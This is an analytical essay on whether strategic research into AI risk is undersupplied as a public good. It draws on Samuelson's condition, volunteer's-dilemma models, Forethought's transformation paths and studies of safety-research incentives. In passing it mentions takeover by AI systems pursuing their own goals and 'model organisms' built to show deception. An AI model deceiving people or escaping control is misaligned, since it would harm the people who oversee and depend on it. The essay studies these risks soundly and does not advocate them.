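# Shared strategic analysis of AI risk as an undersupplied public good

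## What strategic analysis of AI risk is, and what makes something a public good

Strategic analysis of AI risk is research into which dangers from advanced artificial intelligence come first, which actions would reduce them, and how to divide money and people among those actions. Foundations that fund AI safety work, AI companies, government departments and campaign groups can all use it. Because one published analysis can serve all of them, each has some reason to let somebody else pay for it. Economists call goods with this property public goods, and they generally expect voluntary payment to produce too few of them. It is not obvious that strategic analysis fits this description. Some of it circulates only in private, and the published arguments about AI and public goods are mostly about safe AI systems, or the technical research that makes them safe, rather than strategic analysis.

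### Strategy among other kinds of research

In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson wrote an essay to describe strategy research and to argue that it should have high priority in work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster). The essay also gave reasons for the founding of Convergence, the research organisation that published it. The three authors sorted the work that goes into reaching a goal by how directly it bears on action:

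- **Values research** asks what to care about. It is roughly ethics, and it yields a high-level goal such as minimising existential risk.
- **Strategy research** asks how best to reach that goal, for instance how to split resources among several existential risks, given how large each one is and how soon it may arrive.
- **Tactics research** takes one piece of the strategic plan and asks how to carry it out. If the plan calls for less competition in the race to human-level AI, a tactical question is how to build trust between the US and Chinese governments.
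- **Implementation** is the doing, which can mean lobbying, hiring or commissioning more research.

Their definition of strategy research, "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level ...", is deliberately loose. Strategy blends into tactics, and they count much fact-finding as strategy research, since a plan that depends on when human-level AI arrives needs an estimate of that date. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, preferred the term "macrostrategy", and "AI strategy" usually means the same research confined to existential risk from AI.

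An organisation that skips this level still has a strategy, but it hasn't examined that strategy. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of someone who assumes that the way to address any important problem is to convince influential people of it. Acting on that assumption can do harm, because a clumsy approach to the wrong officials may make governments less willing to listen later.

They also observe that less direct questions have more widely relevant answers but yield less specific advice. A memo on which officials to email is useful to the campaign group that ordered it and to few others. An estimate of which AI danger comes first is useful to nearly everyone in the field, though it gives none of them advice that specific. The generality that makes research strategic therefore also spreads its benefits over many organisations, so each has less reason to pay for it alone.

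### Why uncertainty about sign matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a case for strategic analysis five years earlier, in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 29* (2015). Bostrom treats a discovery as a way of getting information sooner than it would otherwise have come. Many answers in mathematics and philosophy can wait for later people (or machines) who will be better equipped to find them, but answers about AI safety are often needed sooner. Among urgent projects, he favours those that look good across many scenarios and moral views and in which extra effort achieves a lot. He picks out strategic analysis and capacity building, such as developing a network of well-informed donors.

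In the passage that Rozendal and colleagues quote from the book, Bostrom adds a stronger reason. He writes that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign," meaning that nobody knows whether increasing them would help or hurt.

Analysis is valuable to a funder when it could change the funder's decision. Suppose a foundation is considering a grant whose benefit is between 8 and 12 units, and it has no alternative worth more than 8. A study that finds the exact figure is worth nothing to the foundation, because it would make the grant anyway. Now suppose the benefit is either +10 or −10, with even odds. Without a study, the grant has an expected value of zero. With a study that reliably reveals the sign, the foundation makes the grant only if the benefit is positive, for an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The study is worth 5 units to this foundation, and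 it may be worth something to every other organisation considering the same intervention.

That result depends heavily on the study's reliability. If the study gets the sign right with probability *p*, its value is 5(2*p* − 1), so a study that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth 1 unit and a coin toss is worth nothing. Bostrom's argument establishes that reliable analysis would be very valuable, but not that anyone can produce it.

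A commenter in the reading group objected that preferring robust projects to those with the highest expected value looks like ambiguity aversion, which is usually a mistake. The commenter may be right about robustness, but the argument from sign still holds because its calculation uses only expected value.

Bostrom calls an idea that could overturn priorities a *crucial consideration*. As examples, Rozendal and colleagues cite the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might each be an existential risk. They also say that a field with strategic clarity would know who the relevant actors are, what they can do, what the consequences of their actions would be, which sequences of actions make good plans, how to rank those plans, and that it had missed nothing important. In 2019 they thought that people working on existential risk had only a basic grasp of each of these.

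### An example: which transformation comes first?

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is a fairly typical piece of strategic analysis. It is about which of AI's large effects will arrive first. The candidates include faster economic growth, faster medical research, AI built into the ways people find information and make decisions, mass unemployment, and takeover by AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The order matters because early changes alter who holds power and what tools exist when later ones arrive.

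Forethought sketches example paths to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). In the table, "intelligence explosion" means a runaway process in which AI systems speed up the improvement of AI.

| Path | The world when AGI arrives | Work that gains in value |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, until a breakthrough brings very rapid progress | Preparing to automate safety research; preparing a coordinated slowdown |
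| Turbocharged economy | AI is a far bigger political issue, and governments may struggle to keep up with industry | Putting huge amounts of automated labour to good use; plans that need strong political will |
| Epistemics first | People already rely on AI to find information, decide and coordinate | Ambitious plans for coordination; safeguards against AI tools that mislead their users |

Forethought tentatively concludes that the case for concentrating on the silent path is weak, though it does not think doing so is clearly wrong. It suspects that this path gets too much attention because it is easy to picture. Its reasons are that technology seldom advances in large jumps, that today's systems already seem close to powering big changes, and that people can adopt a new technology quickly once it is good enough. It grants that if the silent path is the true one, few others will be preparing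 for it, so each person who does prepare matters more. But it also thinks, without much confidence, that the interventions people propose for the silent path are often underwhelming.

Forethought argues that only people living before the first transformation can shape it, and that the order in which transformations happen may also be open to influence. It would like AI tools for reasoning and coordination to come early, so that they are in place when harder problems arise. A researcher who accepts this view would see speeding up these tools as good, but a campaigner who thinks all acceleration of AI is harmful would not.

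Forethought does not sort its advice by reader, but most of it has a natural addressee:

- A *funder* who expected epistemics to come first would move some money from preparations for sudden superintelligence towards AI tools for forecasting and coordination, and towards ways of measuring which tools deserve trust.
- An *AI company* would bring such tools forward in its own plans.
- A *government* has most to do on the turbocharged path. There Forethought wants legal frameworks for AI agents of about human ability and, in the newsletter edition, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, contingency plans in case governments fall behind private groups or stop serving their citizens.
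- A *campaign group* might press for a slowdown now if it believed in the silent path. If it expected economic upheaval first, it could plan for a later moment when AI dominates politics and voters demand action.

Probably none of them would change very much on the strength of this article alone. Forethought attaches no probabilities to the paths, so a funder cannot use the article to set a budget, and the authors are more confident that the question of order matters than in their answers to it. In a follow-up to the 2019 essay, Convergence Analysis divided strategy research into mapping the possible actions and consequences, combining actions into strategies, modelling what each strategy would cause, and ranking the strategies. Forethought has done a lot of mapping, some modelling and little ranking. An organisation that wanted the ranking would have to do it itself or pay someone else to.

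### The economic terms

Forethought's article is free to read online, which makes it a convenient object for the definitions.

A good is *non-rival* when one person's use of it leaves no less for others. An article on AI risk is non-rival because it is as useful to the eleventh organisation that reads it as to the first. Researchers' time is rival, because an hour that one of them spends advising a single foundation in private can't be used to help anyone else.

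A good is *excludable* when its supplier can withhold it from people who do not pay, as with a subscription journal or a consultant's report to a client. A non-rival good restricted to members is a *club good*. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give academic journals as an example in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). Strategic analysis of AI has also had clubs, with access through personal connections rather than subscriptions. In the discussion under the 2019 essay, a commenter said he had heard that people at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI were doing a fair amount of AI strategy work in non-public Google documents. This is hearsay, but a co-author of the essay agreed that he was not well connected to those discussions.

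A *public good* is both non-rival and non-excludable. Forethought's article qualifies because Forethought chose to publish it. Before publication it was excludable, since Forethought could have sent it to only three donors. Clean air differs because no supplier decides who breathes it.

*Free riding* means using a good while leaving others to pay for it. A foundation is free riding if it reads the article and redirects its grants but pays nothing towards Forethought's salaries. This need not be dishonest, and Forethought presumably hopes for such readers. The problem arises when every foundation waits for another to pay, so nobody writes the article. Economists call this *undersupply*, meaning that one more piece of research would be worth more to all its users combined than it would cost to produce, but nobody produces it.

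### Three goods that share a name

People who call AI safety a public good may mean several things. Blomquist and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, compared recent international statements that use the phrase or one like it. In a 2024 statement from Venice, a group of leading AI scientists applied it to AI safety itself, chiefly in the sense of technical safeguards and verification. The signatories of the Manhattan Declaration, from the same month, cared more about shared scientific understanding. Blomquist and colleagues separate the core good, such as safe and controllable AI systems, from the tools and knowledge that help provide it. The core good can be fully public even where the tools are rival or excludable.

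**A world safe from AI** is the clearest of these public goods. If nobody builds an AI system that escapes human control, every country benefits, including those that spent nothing on prevention. A company that invests in safety bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to others, so Blomquist and colleagues think markets may provide too little safety. They also say safety may be a weakest-link problem, in which unsafe development in one place endangers everyone, however careful the rest are.

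**Technical safety research**, the study of how to make AI systems reliable and controllable, is only partly a public good. Its findings are non-rival, but a company can keep them secret or patent them, at least for a while. Much of the work also improves the product. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability research among the areas closely tied to capability, and a company can sell a more reliable model. Companies therefore have a private reason to pay for some safety research, and sometimes to withhold the results.

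Blomquist and colleagues do not treat strategic analysis separately. The closest category in their scheme is shared knowledge of AI's capabilities and risks, so applying their argument to strategy extends it. Like technical research, strategic analysis is non-rival and easy to withhold, but it seldom improves a product, so an AI company has less to gain from paying for it. Sharing it can also do harm. Rozendal and colleagues warn that actors with conflicting goals can frustrate a plan once they know of it. For example, a campaign group's study of which company would give way first under pressure loses most of its value when that company reads it. Other work, such as Forethought's question about the order of events, stays just as useful however many people read it.

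Because of these differences, a shortage of one good is poor evidence for a shortage of another. The world could have far too little safety but enough analysis. Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge that enough strategic knowledge may already exist but that few people are willing and able to act on it. In that case, the money should go to lobbying or implementation, and another study would add little. Conversely, companies might fund technical safety research generously because customers want dependable systems, while no one pays to find out which dangers that research should address first.

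## The free-rider argument, premise by premise

The case that free riding leaves the world short of strategic analysis is a reconstruction. Nobody appears to have set it out in print for strategic analysis in particular. Its parts come from the general economics of public goods and from people writing about other kinds of AI safety work. It has five premises:

1. The analysis is non-rival.
2. Its producers cannot charge most of the organisations that use it, or choose not to.
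3. Each organisation that might pay counts mainly the benefit to itself.
4. No single user gains enough to pay for the right amount.
5. More analysis would be worth its cost.

Suppose a study would help ten organisations. All ten can use the same copy, so its value is the sum of their benefits. The study is free, so someone has to donate the money for the researchers' salaries. An organisation that counts only its own benefit stops donating once another dollar of research brings it less than a dollar, even if the other nine would still gain from that dollar. A very large user might benefit so much that it pays for the right amount of research anyway, but without such a user, spending stops too early.

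The argument needs its last premise because an organisation can badly want an answer that more funding wouldn't produce. If extra funding would only produce vague or unreliable reports, organisations would still free ride, but they would lose little by doing so. The claim that each organisation counts mainly its own benefit is open to doubt, since many of these organisations want to reduce the same risks for everyone.

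### Samuelson's condition

Anyone who claims there is too little of something needs a standard for the right amount. Paul Samuelson supplied the usual standard in 1954, in a theory that took up two and a half pages (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). He later described his paper as a mathematical exposition of a theory that went back some 75 years, to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers.

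Take a private good first, such as an hour of a consultant's time. A client should keep buying hours until the last one is worth just what it costs. Nobody else gets that hour, so nobody else's benefit matters. With a non-rival good, every user gets every unit, so the benefits have to go into the sum together:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first user, meaning what one more unit is worth to it in dollars, and so on up to the *n*th user. MC is the marginal cost, or what that unit costs to produce. If the left side is larger than the right, there is too little of the good. A user acting alone compares only its own term with the cost, and this is where the shortfall comes from. (Samuelson worked with the amount of private goods that each person would give up for a little more of the public good. When everyone measures benefits in dollars, that comes to much the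 same thing.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob and Sally, who would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Together they value the station at 200, so it is worth building. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays for all of it, Bob gets 100 for nothing, and if she pays nothing, Bob loses 50 by building it himself. So Bob does better by not contributing, whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so they end up with no station. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for both than cooperating.

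If the station instead costs 80, Bob gains 20 by building it alone, so it gets built even though Sally free rides. The premise that no single user gains enough to pay for the good alone excludes cases like this. If one foundation values a study at more than its full price, the other readers can free ride without causing any undersupply of that study.

### Ten organisations

Unlike a radio station, which either exists or doesn't, research can be supplied in larger or smaller amounts. Suppose ten organisations each value a total of G dollars spent on analysis at $200,000 × ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of spending gives each organisation the same added benefit, about $139,000, so each further dollar adds a little less than the last. One more dollar of spending is worth 200,000/G dollars to each organisation.

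If G is the total given so far, an organisation acting alone is willing to add a dollar as long as 200,000/G is more than 1. Once G reaches 200,000 dollars, none of the ten organisations gains by adding more, whether one of them gave everything or each gave 20,000.

Samuelson's condition puts the best total at $2 million, the value of G at which the ten marginal benefits, 10 × 200,000/G, add up to the cost of one dollar. The organisations therefore spend a tenth of the best amount.

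Moving to the best amount, 2 million dollars, would bring each organisation another 200,000 × ln 10, or about 460,000 dollars of benefit. If they shared the extra cost equally, each would pay 180,000 more, so each would be about 280,000 dollars better off, and the ten together about 2.8 million. But an organisation that paid the extra 1.8 million by itself would lose more than 1.3 million.

The factor of ten comes from the logarithm. Other curves give quite different answers, even if they all lead the organisations to spend 200,000 dollars when each acts alone:

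| Shape of each organisation's benefit | Effect of quadrupling spending on the value of the next dollar | Best total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off towards a ceiling (a constant minus a multiple of 1/G) | Falls to a sixteenth | About 632,000 dollars | 3.2 times |
| Logarithm | Falls to a quarter | 2 million dollars | 10 times |
| Square root | Falls to a half | 20 million dollars | 100 times |

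In general, if the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to G raised to the power *k*, then *n* identical organisations underspend by a factor of *n* to the power 1/*k*. A logarithmic value function has *k* = 1, and a square-root function has *k* = ½.

It isn't clear which curve strategic analysis follows. If there are a few big questions about priorities, and more work after that only refines the answers, the curve flattens early and the shortfall is small. If each important discovery opens up several others, the curve flattens late and the shortfall is larger. So a foundation that accepts all five premises can conclude that analysis is undersupplied, but not whether the world needs another 400,000 dollars of it or another 20 million.

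The arithmetic also counts ten separate studies costing 20,000 dollars each as equal to one study costing 200,000. If the ten studies repeat one another, the organisations get even less for their money than the arithmetic implies.

Asking users what they want doesn't settle the matter. A government that could observe everyone's benefits could charge each user its marginal benefit, a scheme known as Lindahl taxes. In the example, each organisation would pay 200,000 dollars, or ten cents of every dollar spent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, nobody can observe preferences, and people who expect to pay according to their stated benefit have a reason to understate it. When a foundation pays the whole bill and asks other organisations whether they want more research, they presumably tend to overstate their benefit instead, because they won't have to pay.

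### Does a bigger group do worse?

The economist Mancur Olson made group size central to this subject in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He thought small groups might well provide themselves with a collective good because some member would want it enough to provide it. Larger groups, he thought, would fall further short of the best amount and be less likely to provide the good at all.

The ten-organisation example supports only part of this. With *n* organisations, total spending stays at 200,000 dollars however large *n* gets, while the best total is 200,000 × *n*. An eleventh organisation that reads everything and pays nothing therefore raises the best total from 2 million to 2.2 million dollars, and the shortfall grows by 200,000. This larger shortfall is a missed opportunity, but it leaves nobody worse off, because the first ten have as much analysis as before and the newcomer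 has gained.

Olson's more pessimistic claims fit goods whose benefits members must divide, so that each member of a larger group gets a smaller share. Readers of a published report don't have to divide its benefits. For such non-rival goods, John Chamberlin showed in 1974 that total provision normally rises towards a limit as a group grows. Each member gives less, but the new members' contributions more than make up the difference.

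The sociologist Pamela Oliver also objected to Olson on empirical grounds, citing findings that larger groups often do better at collective action. She thought this made sense because they have more resources and more potential contributors, and wrote that when theory and findings conflict, the fault usually lies with the theory. Her point has some force here, since a larger field is more likely to include one foundation that is rich enough, or worried enough, to pay for a large research programme alone. If more organisations come to care about AI risk, the shortfall could therefore grow in theory while it becomes more likely that somebody fills part of it.

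### When one reader's gain is another's loss

In his chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan calls the orthodox definition of a pure public good highly restrictive, and some strategic analysis does not meet it.

Whether a good is rival depends on its users' circumstances as well as on the good itself. Suppose an AI company commissions a study of which safety rules governments will probably adopt over the next three years. Anyone could read the study without using it up, but much of its value lies in preparing before competitors do, and that value shrinks with each competitor that reads it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about cinemas, where a viewer may or may not enjoy a film less because someone else is there, depending on where that person sits and how much the viewer likes company.

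The free-rider argument does not apply to a study like this, because the company keeps most of the gain and so has a good reason to pay. Its competitors have the same reason, and if three companies each spend 200,000 dollars on the same question, they will have spent 600,000 dollars on one answer. The waste comes from repetition and secrecy, so a foundation that paid for a fourth study would not reduce it unless it published the result.

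Advice fitted to one client, such as a memo on how a particular foundation should rearrange its grants, is non-rival but has few other users. If one organisation in the ten-organisation example keeps its original benefit curve and each of the other nine gets a tenth of that benefit, the client acting alone still spends 200,000 dollars, but the best total is now 380,000. The shortfall drops from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.9. If the other nine get nothing from the memo, Samuelson's sum contains only the client's benefit, and the client buys the right amount without any help.

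Non-rivalry is therefore a much safer premise for a question such as which AI danger will come first than for a question about one company's market or one foundation's portfolio. But a count of people who do "AI strategy" includes those working on both kinds of question, so it doesn't show how many work on the questions where free riding could matter.

### Charging for analysis

The premise that producers don't charge most users is even weaker if it means they can't. A consultancy sells its reports, and the fee covers the researchers' time. If a client wants an answer badly enough to pay that fee, the consultancy produces the report even if no one else would have paid.

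A market of this kind leaves out questions that many organisations care about a little but none cares about enough to fund alone. Suppose a study costs 150,000 dollars and is worth 40,000 to each of ten organisations. Its total benefit would be 400,000 dollars, but no single client will order it. The client can also shape a study by choosing which options the researchers compare. Even if the client later agrees to make the study freely available, it may not answer other readers' questions.

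A members' subscription gets round the first difficulty by collecting a little from many. But excluding those who don't pay can cure underproduction and still leave too few people with access. Suppose a report costs 150,000 dollars to produce, and five organisations value it at 60,000 dollars each and another five at 10,000 each. A publisher who must set one price does best at 60,000, which brings in 300,000 dollars from five buyers. The report gets written at a profit, but the other five organisations go without and lose 50,000 dollars of benefit between them, although sending them copies would have cost next to nothing.

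It may also be hard to exclude people from strategic analysis for long. A buyer can't easily judge an analysis before reading it, and has less reason to pay after reading it. Strategic conclusions are often short enough to repeat in conversation. They can also leak through behaviour. If a foundation reads a confidential report and then moves its published grants to another area, outsiders can guess roughly what it learned. The detailed reasoning is easier to keep private, but many readers would be content with the conclusion.

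A producer that wants to influence how others act has a reason to give its work away, because a price would drive off readers. It then depends on donors for its salaries, so it may be eager to do more and still lack the money. But the absence of a price is not straightforward evidence of market failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a suggestion that some goods are public because governments provide them for free, which leaves private firms no reason to invent ways of charging. The same could be true of goods that foundations fund. If grants already pay for free reports on AI risk, a subscription service would struggle to compete, and its absence would be weak evidence that users wouldn't pay if they had to.

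Another reply to the free-rider argument is that an organisation can benefit from publishing analysis even if it gives the analysis away. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a version of this reply. It argues that if AI strategists delay their recommendations, others will make recommendations instead and gain the reputation for doing so, and that people who gain standing early tend to have more influence later. A research organisation might therefore pay for analysis out of self-interest, as a form of advertising.

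Suppose that every dollar an organisation spends on published analysis earns it 50 cents' worth of reputation. Suppose also that each organisation gains reputation only at the expense of the others, so that it adds nothing to the benefit of the ten as a group. In the original example with the logarithm, each organisation would then keep spending until another dollar of analysis was worth only 50 cents to it, not counting reputation. Total spending would be 400,000 dollars, which is twice the earlier figure but still a fifth of the best one. Reputation would have to return 90 cents on the dollar to bring spending up to the best total of 2 million, and above 90 cents the ten would spend too much.

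So reputation can shrink the shortfall, and a large enough reward could in principle reverse it. But the reward also goes to work that is early and visible, which is not necessarily correct. A confident forecast of the next transformation may win its author a hearing in government, while checking somebody else's forecast or ranking twenty unglamorous interventions will probably win much less. A field that runs on reputation could therefore have plenty of confident forecasts while nobody funds the checking and ranking.

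### Arguments about neighbouring goods

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) comes closest to making the free-rider argument for strategic analysis. The paper is about robustness, the ability of policies and institutions to keep working when their assumptions fail or something unexpected happens. Mengesha thinks current efforts concentrate on preventing AI accidents and neglect the response if prevention fails, and he proposes a public registry of crisis plans. He describes robustness as a public good whose benefits spread across many parties, while the burden falls on those who must slow development, deploy their systems more narrowly or keep resources on standby. He expects parties to free ride or hold out, as they usually do in such cases.

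Part of robustness is strategic analysis. To turn a general promise of safety into definite rules, a company must map out scenarios and find indicators that would show which one is coming true. Mengesha notes that this takes a substantial initial investment and continuing work afterwards. False alarms damage credibility, and missed warnings let harm build up. If nobody maintains the indicators, monitoring dwindles to occasional check-ins that give no useful warning, which makes further investment look even less worthwhile.

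But Mengesha also describes a cause that has little to do with free riding. He argues that companies resist precise commitments because vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A company with this motive might not want the analysis even if somebody else paid for it, so sharing the cost would solve free riding but might not overcome this resistance. Mengesha argues from incentives and from other fields such as nuclear safety, and he doesn't estimate how large the shortfall is.

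Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar argument about technical safety research in more economic detail. A company that funds exploratory research bears a fixed upfront cost, while much of the benefit spills over to competitors who can use the findings. Economists find such spillovers especially often with intangible assets such as algorithms. Trout distinguishes exploratory work from small improvements to known methods. He is not surprised that AI companies have invested heavily in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, because this work also improves their products. Work on rare catastrophes doesn't reliably offer that advantage, and he strongly suspects that exploratory safety research is undersupplied.

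Trout's evidence includes a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have more or much more priority, compared with 68 per cent the year before. When the question gave more examples of everyday harms, such as biased decisions, the combined share stayed about the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey suggests that experts wanted more safety research, but it can't show that spillovers caused the shortage, since the experts would presumably have answered the same way if companies had simply thought the risks were remote.

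Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI products, though he says the company did not fund the research. He proposes requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophe, perhaps through a single insurer or a mutual that the developers own together. This follows fairly directly from Samuelson's condition. An insurer covering all ten organisations in the earlier example would pay for accidents at any of them, so it would count all ten benefits as its own and choose to spend 2 million dollars. Trout acknowledges that insurers wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on their clients' products. They also seem likely to fund only some strategic analysis. Estimates of which catastrophes are likely and how bad they would be are clearly useful to an insurer, but a study of how campaigners should divide their time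 is much less so.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback and 19 were about interpretability, which tries to describe what goes on inside a model in terms people can understand. The study also examines companies' incentives to do each kind of research, based on whether it would help their reputation, help them comply with regulation or make their products more useful.

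They picked out some areas with few papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

- Two papers dealt with safety by design, which means building systems that are safe from the ground up. Work of this kind is slow and sits badly with companies' short-term priorities.
- One paper dealt with model organisms of misalignment, which are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build to show faults such as deception. A company that publishes such work may alarm the public, encourage regulation and make itself more liable if it later releases a faulty product.
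- No paper mainly concerned safety in interactions between several AI systems, where it can be hard to say whose system caused a failure. Google DeepMind had done relevant work that fell outside the search.

The counts are more than two years old and exclude research that companies kept to themselves. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons companies might not publish, including the risk of helping competitors or foreign governments and the effort of writing a paper. They also warn that their findings can't identify good funding opportunities without a judgement of how promising each area is. Governments, universities and foundations may also be working on areas that companies neglect, so those areas may not be neglected overall.

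Their reasoning about model organisms applies to strategic analysis better than their counts do. A company that commissioned a study of whether its own plans made the world safer would run the same risk. The study might find that the company should slow down, and a regulator, journalist or opposing lawyer could then quote it. Together with Mengesha's point about vagueness, this suggests that some analysis isn't done because the organisations best placed to pay for it would rather not know the results. Cost-sharing among companies therefore looks like the least useful remedy for free riding here, and money from somebody with no stake in the results would work better.

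Writers who want more strategic analysis have mostly argued for it without the free-rider argument. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an online essay, applies a standard test from effective altruism, which asks how much is at stake, how far additional effort would help, and how few people already work on the problem. It finds that few people estimate the quantities that matter to AI strategy, and that even fewer combine the estimates into a model that could guide action. It also argues that the work has become easier, especially because there is more evidence that transformative AI could arrive within ten years. All of this could be true even if nobody were free riding. Research can be scarce because users wait for one another to pay, because funders doubt it would be any good, or because few people can do it well. An agreement to share the cost should produce more research fairly quickly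 if users are waiting for one another, but it would mostly raise the salaries of current researchers if the shortage is of capable people.

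## When organisations want the same thing: coordination failure without free riding

The premise that each organisation counts mainly the benefit to itself fits an AI company much better than a charity. Many organisations that work on AI risk are charities whose stated aim is to reduce a danger to everybody. If one of them pays for a study that helps nine other groups do that, it has got what it wanted. It also has no motive to free ride on another charity with the same goal, because it values that charity's dollars as much as its own.

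In the earlier spending example, ten organisations together spent a tenth of the best total only because each ignored the benefit to the other nine. Ten charities that counted everyone's benefit would spend the full amount. If the organisations that might pay for strategic analysis share one goal, the free-rider argument fails for them, and any shortage must have another cause.

Organisations that want the same thing may not know what the others are doing. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) distinguishes coordination problems, where the parties' interests mostly align, from races, where one party can gain at the expense of the rest. Collective action is generally easier when interests align, but it can still fail.

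### Ten organisations and one report

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which any one member of a group can provide something for everybody, at a loss to that member alone. Suppose ten organisations could all use the same report. It is worth 1 to each of them, any organisation that writes it loses 0.5, and a second copy adds nothing. They decide whether to write it at the same time, without talking. An organisation that writes the report ends up with 0.5 for certain, while one that doesn't gets 1 if somebody else does and 0 if nobody does.

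Diekmann pointed out that the best choice here depends on what the others do. An organisation that knew the other nine would do nothing would write the report itself. This differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma over the radio station, where Sally did better by refusing to pay whether or not Bob paid.

The game has ten equilibria in which exactly one organisation writes, but nothing tells the ten which one it should be. If they are all alike and all reason alike, the only equilibrium open to them is one in which each writes with the same probability. Let *q* be the chance that any one organisation does not write, *b* the benefit, *c* the cost and *n* the number of organisations. An organisation will leave the choice to chance only if writing and not writing are equally good for it:

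b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

The left side is the payoff from writing, and the right side is the benefit multiplied by the chance that at least one of the others writes. Solving for *q* gives (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), so the chance that all *n* do nothing is *q^n* = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

With these numbers *q* is about 0.926, so each organisation has about a 7 per cent chance of writing the report. The chance that nobody writes it is 0.5^(10/9), or about 46 per cent, even though it would cost 0.5 and be worth 10 to the group. Each organisation's expected payoff is 0.5, the same as it would get by writing the report itself.

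Suppose each organisation now counts the benefit to all ten. The report is then worth 10 and still costs 0.5, but writing it matters only if the other nine organisations write nothing. Writing and not writing are equally good when 10q⁹ = 0.5, so *q* is 0.05^(1/9), or about 0.717. The chance that nobody writes falls to 0.05^(10/9), about 4 per cent. But each organisation now has a 28 per cent chance of writing, so on average 2.8 of them write the same report. The chance that exactly one organisation writes is only 14 per cent.

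The group's expected total value is about 8.2, compared with 9.5 if exactly one organisation wrote a report. Roughly seven-tenths of that loss comes from surplus reports, and the rest comes from the small risk that nobody writes one.

If the ten charities must all follow the same rule and can't communicate, 28 per cent is the best probability they could choose. Ten self-interested organisations would also do better if they all used it, since each would expect 0.82 instead of 0.5, but any one of them could then gain by dropping out. Diekmann considered this approach, known as superrationality, in which each player does what would be best if everyone did it, and noted that it isn't an equilibrium. For the charities it is an equilibrium, because they fully share a goal.

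The contrast is sharper with more organisations. Among 50, the chance that none writes a report rises to 49 per cent if they are self-interested and drops below 1 per cent if they share a goal, though those that share a goal write 4.5 reports on average. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) found the same pattern in a model of animals that warn one another of predators. When the animals are related, and so gain from one another's survival, the chance that none raises the alarm falls once the group passes a certain size.

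### What people do in the laboratory

In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play the volunteer's dilemma once for money. One volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group ten euros, and each volunteer paid either five or eight euros. Groups had 3, 15, 39 or about 100 members.

At a cost of five euros, the ratio is the same as in the report's example. In the self-interested equilibrium for groups of 15, about 5 per cent of people volunteer and nearly half of all groups have no volunteer. In the experiment, 20 per cent volunteered, and all six groups had at least one volunteer. In a group of 103, about 22 people each paid five euros for something that any one of them could have supplied. Only the groups of three often had no volunteer, a third of them at the lower cost and well over half at the higher.

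Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, ran the game for 20 rounds in groups of up to 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. These results suggest that a field of a dozen or so organisations is more likely to duplicate the analysis than to leave it undone. They are only a rough guide, since giving up five euros is not much like committing two researchers for a year.

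### Announcing who will do it

Now suppose one of the ten organisations announces that it will write the report, and the others believe it. The other nine gain nothing by writing, because a second copy would cost 0.5 and add no benefit. The announcer has no reason to back out, because without a report it would lose 0.5 if it counts only its own benefit and 9.5 if it counts everyone's. The group is therefore certain to get exactly one report and the full net benefit of 9.5.

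Diekmann found a definite answer to how a rational player should act only in the version of the game with free communication. In *More than words*, Feldhaus and Stauf (2015) let one player send a non-binding message about whether she intended to volunteer. The message strongly affected what both she and the recipient did, and the group wasted less.

For self-interested organisations, an announcement partly shifts the dilemma to who will make it, since each would rather someone else did. The announcer gets 0.5 while the rest get 1. Repetition can help. Przepiorka (2021) reports that groups whose members all face the same costs and benefits often learn to take turns. Having one permanent volunteer is just as efficient, but that member bears every cost. Archetti gives the example of Florida scrub jays, which keep watch for predators in shifts with little overlap. He adds that where costs differ,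 the member with the lowest cost will volunteer first. Among research teams, that might be the one that already has the data.

A coordinator could also ask who is willing to write the report and pick one of them by lot. Charities with a common goal could all volunteer, since the group would pay for only one report. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that when the parties are self-interested, the chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the size of the group, even if only one volunteer has to act. The lottery prevents duplication in both cases, but it guarantees a report only if the parties share a goal.

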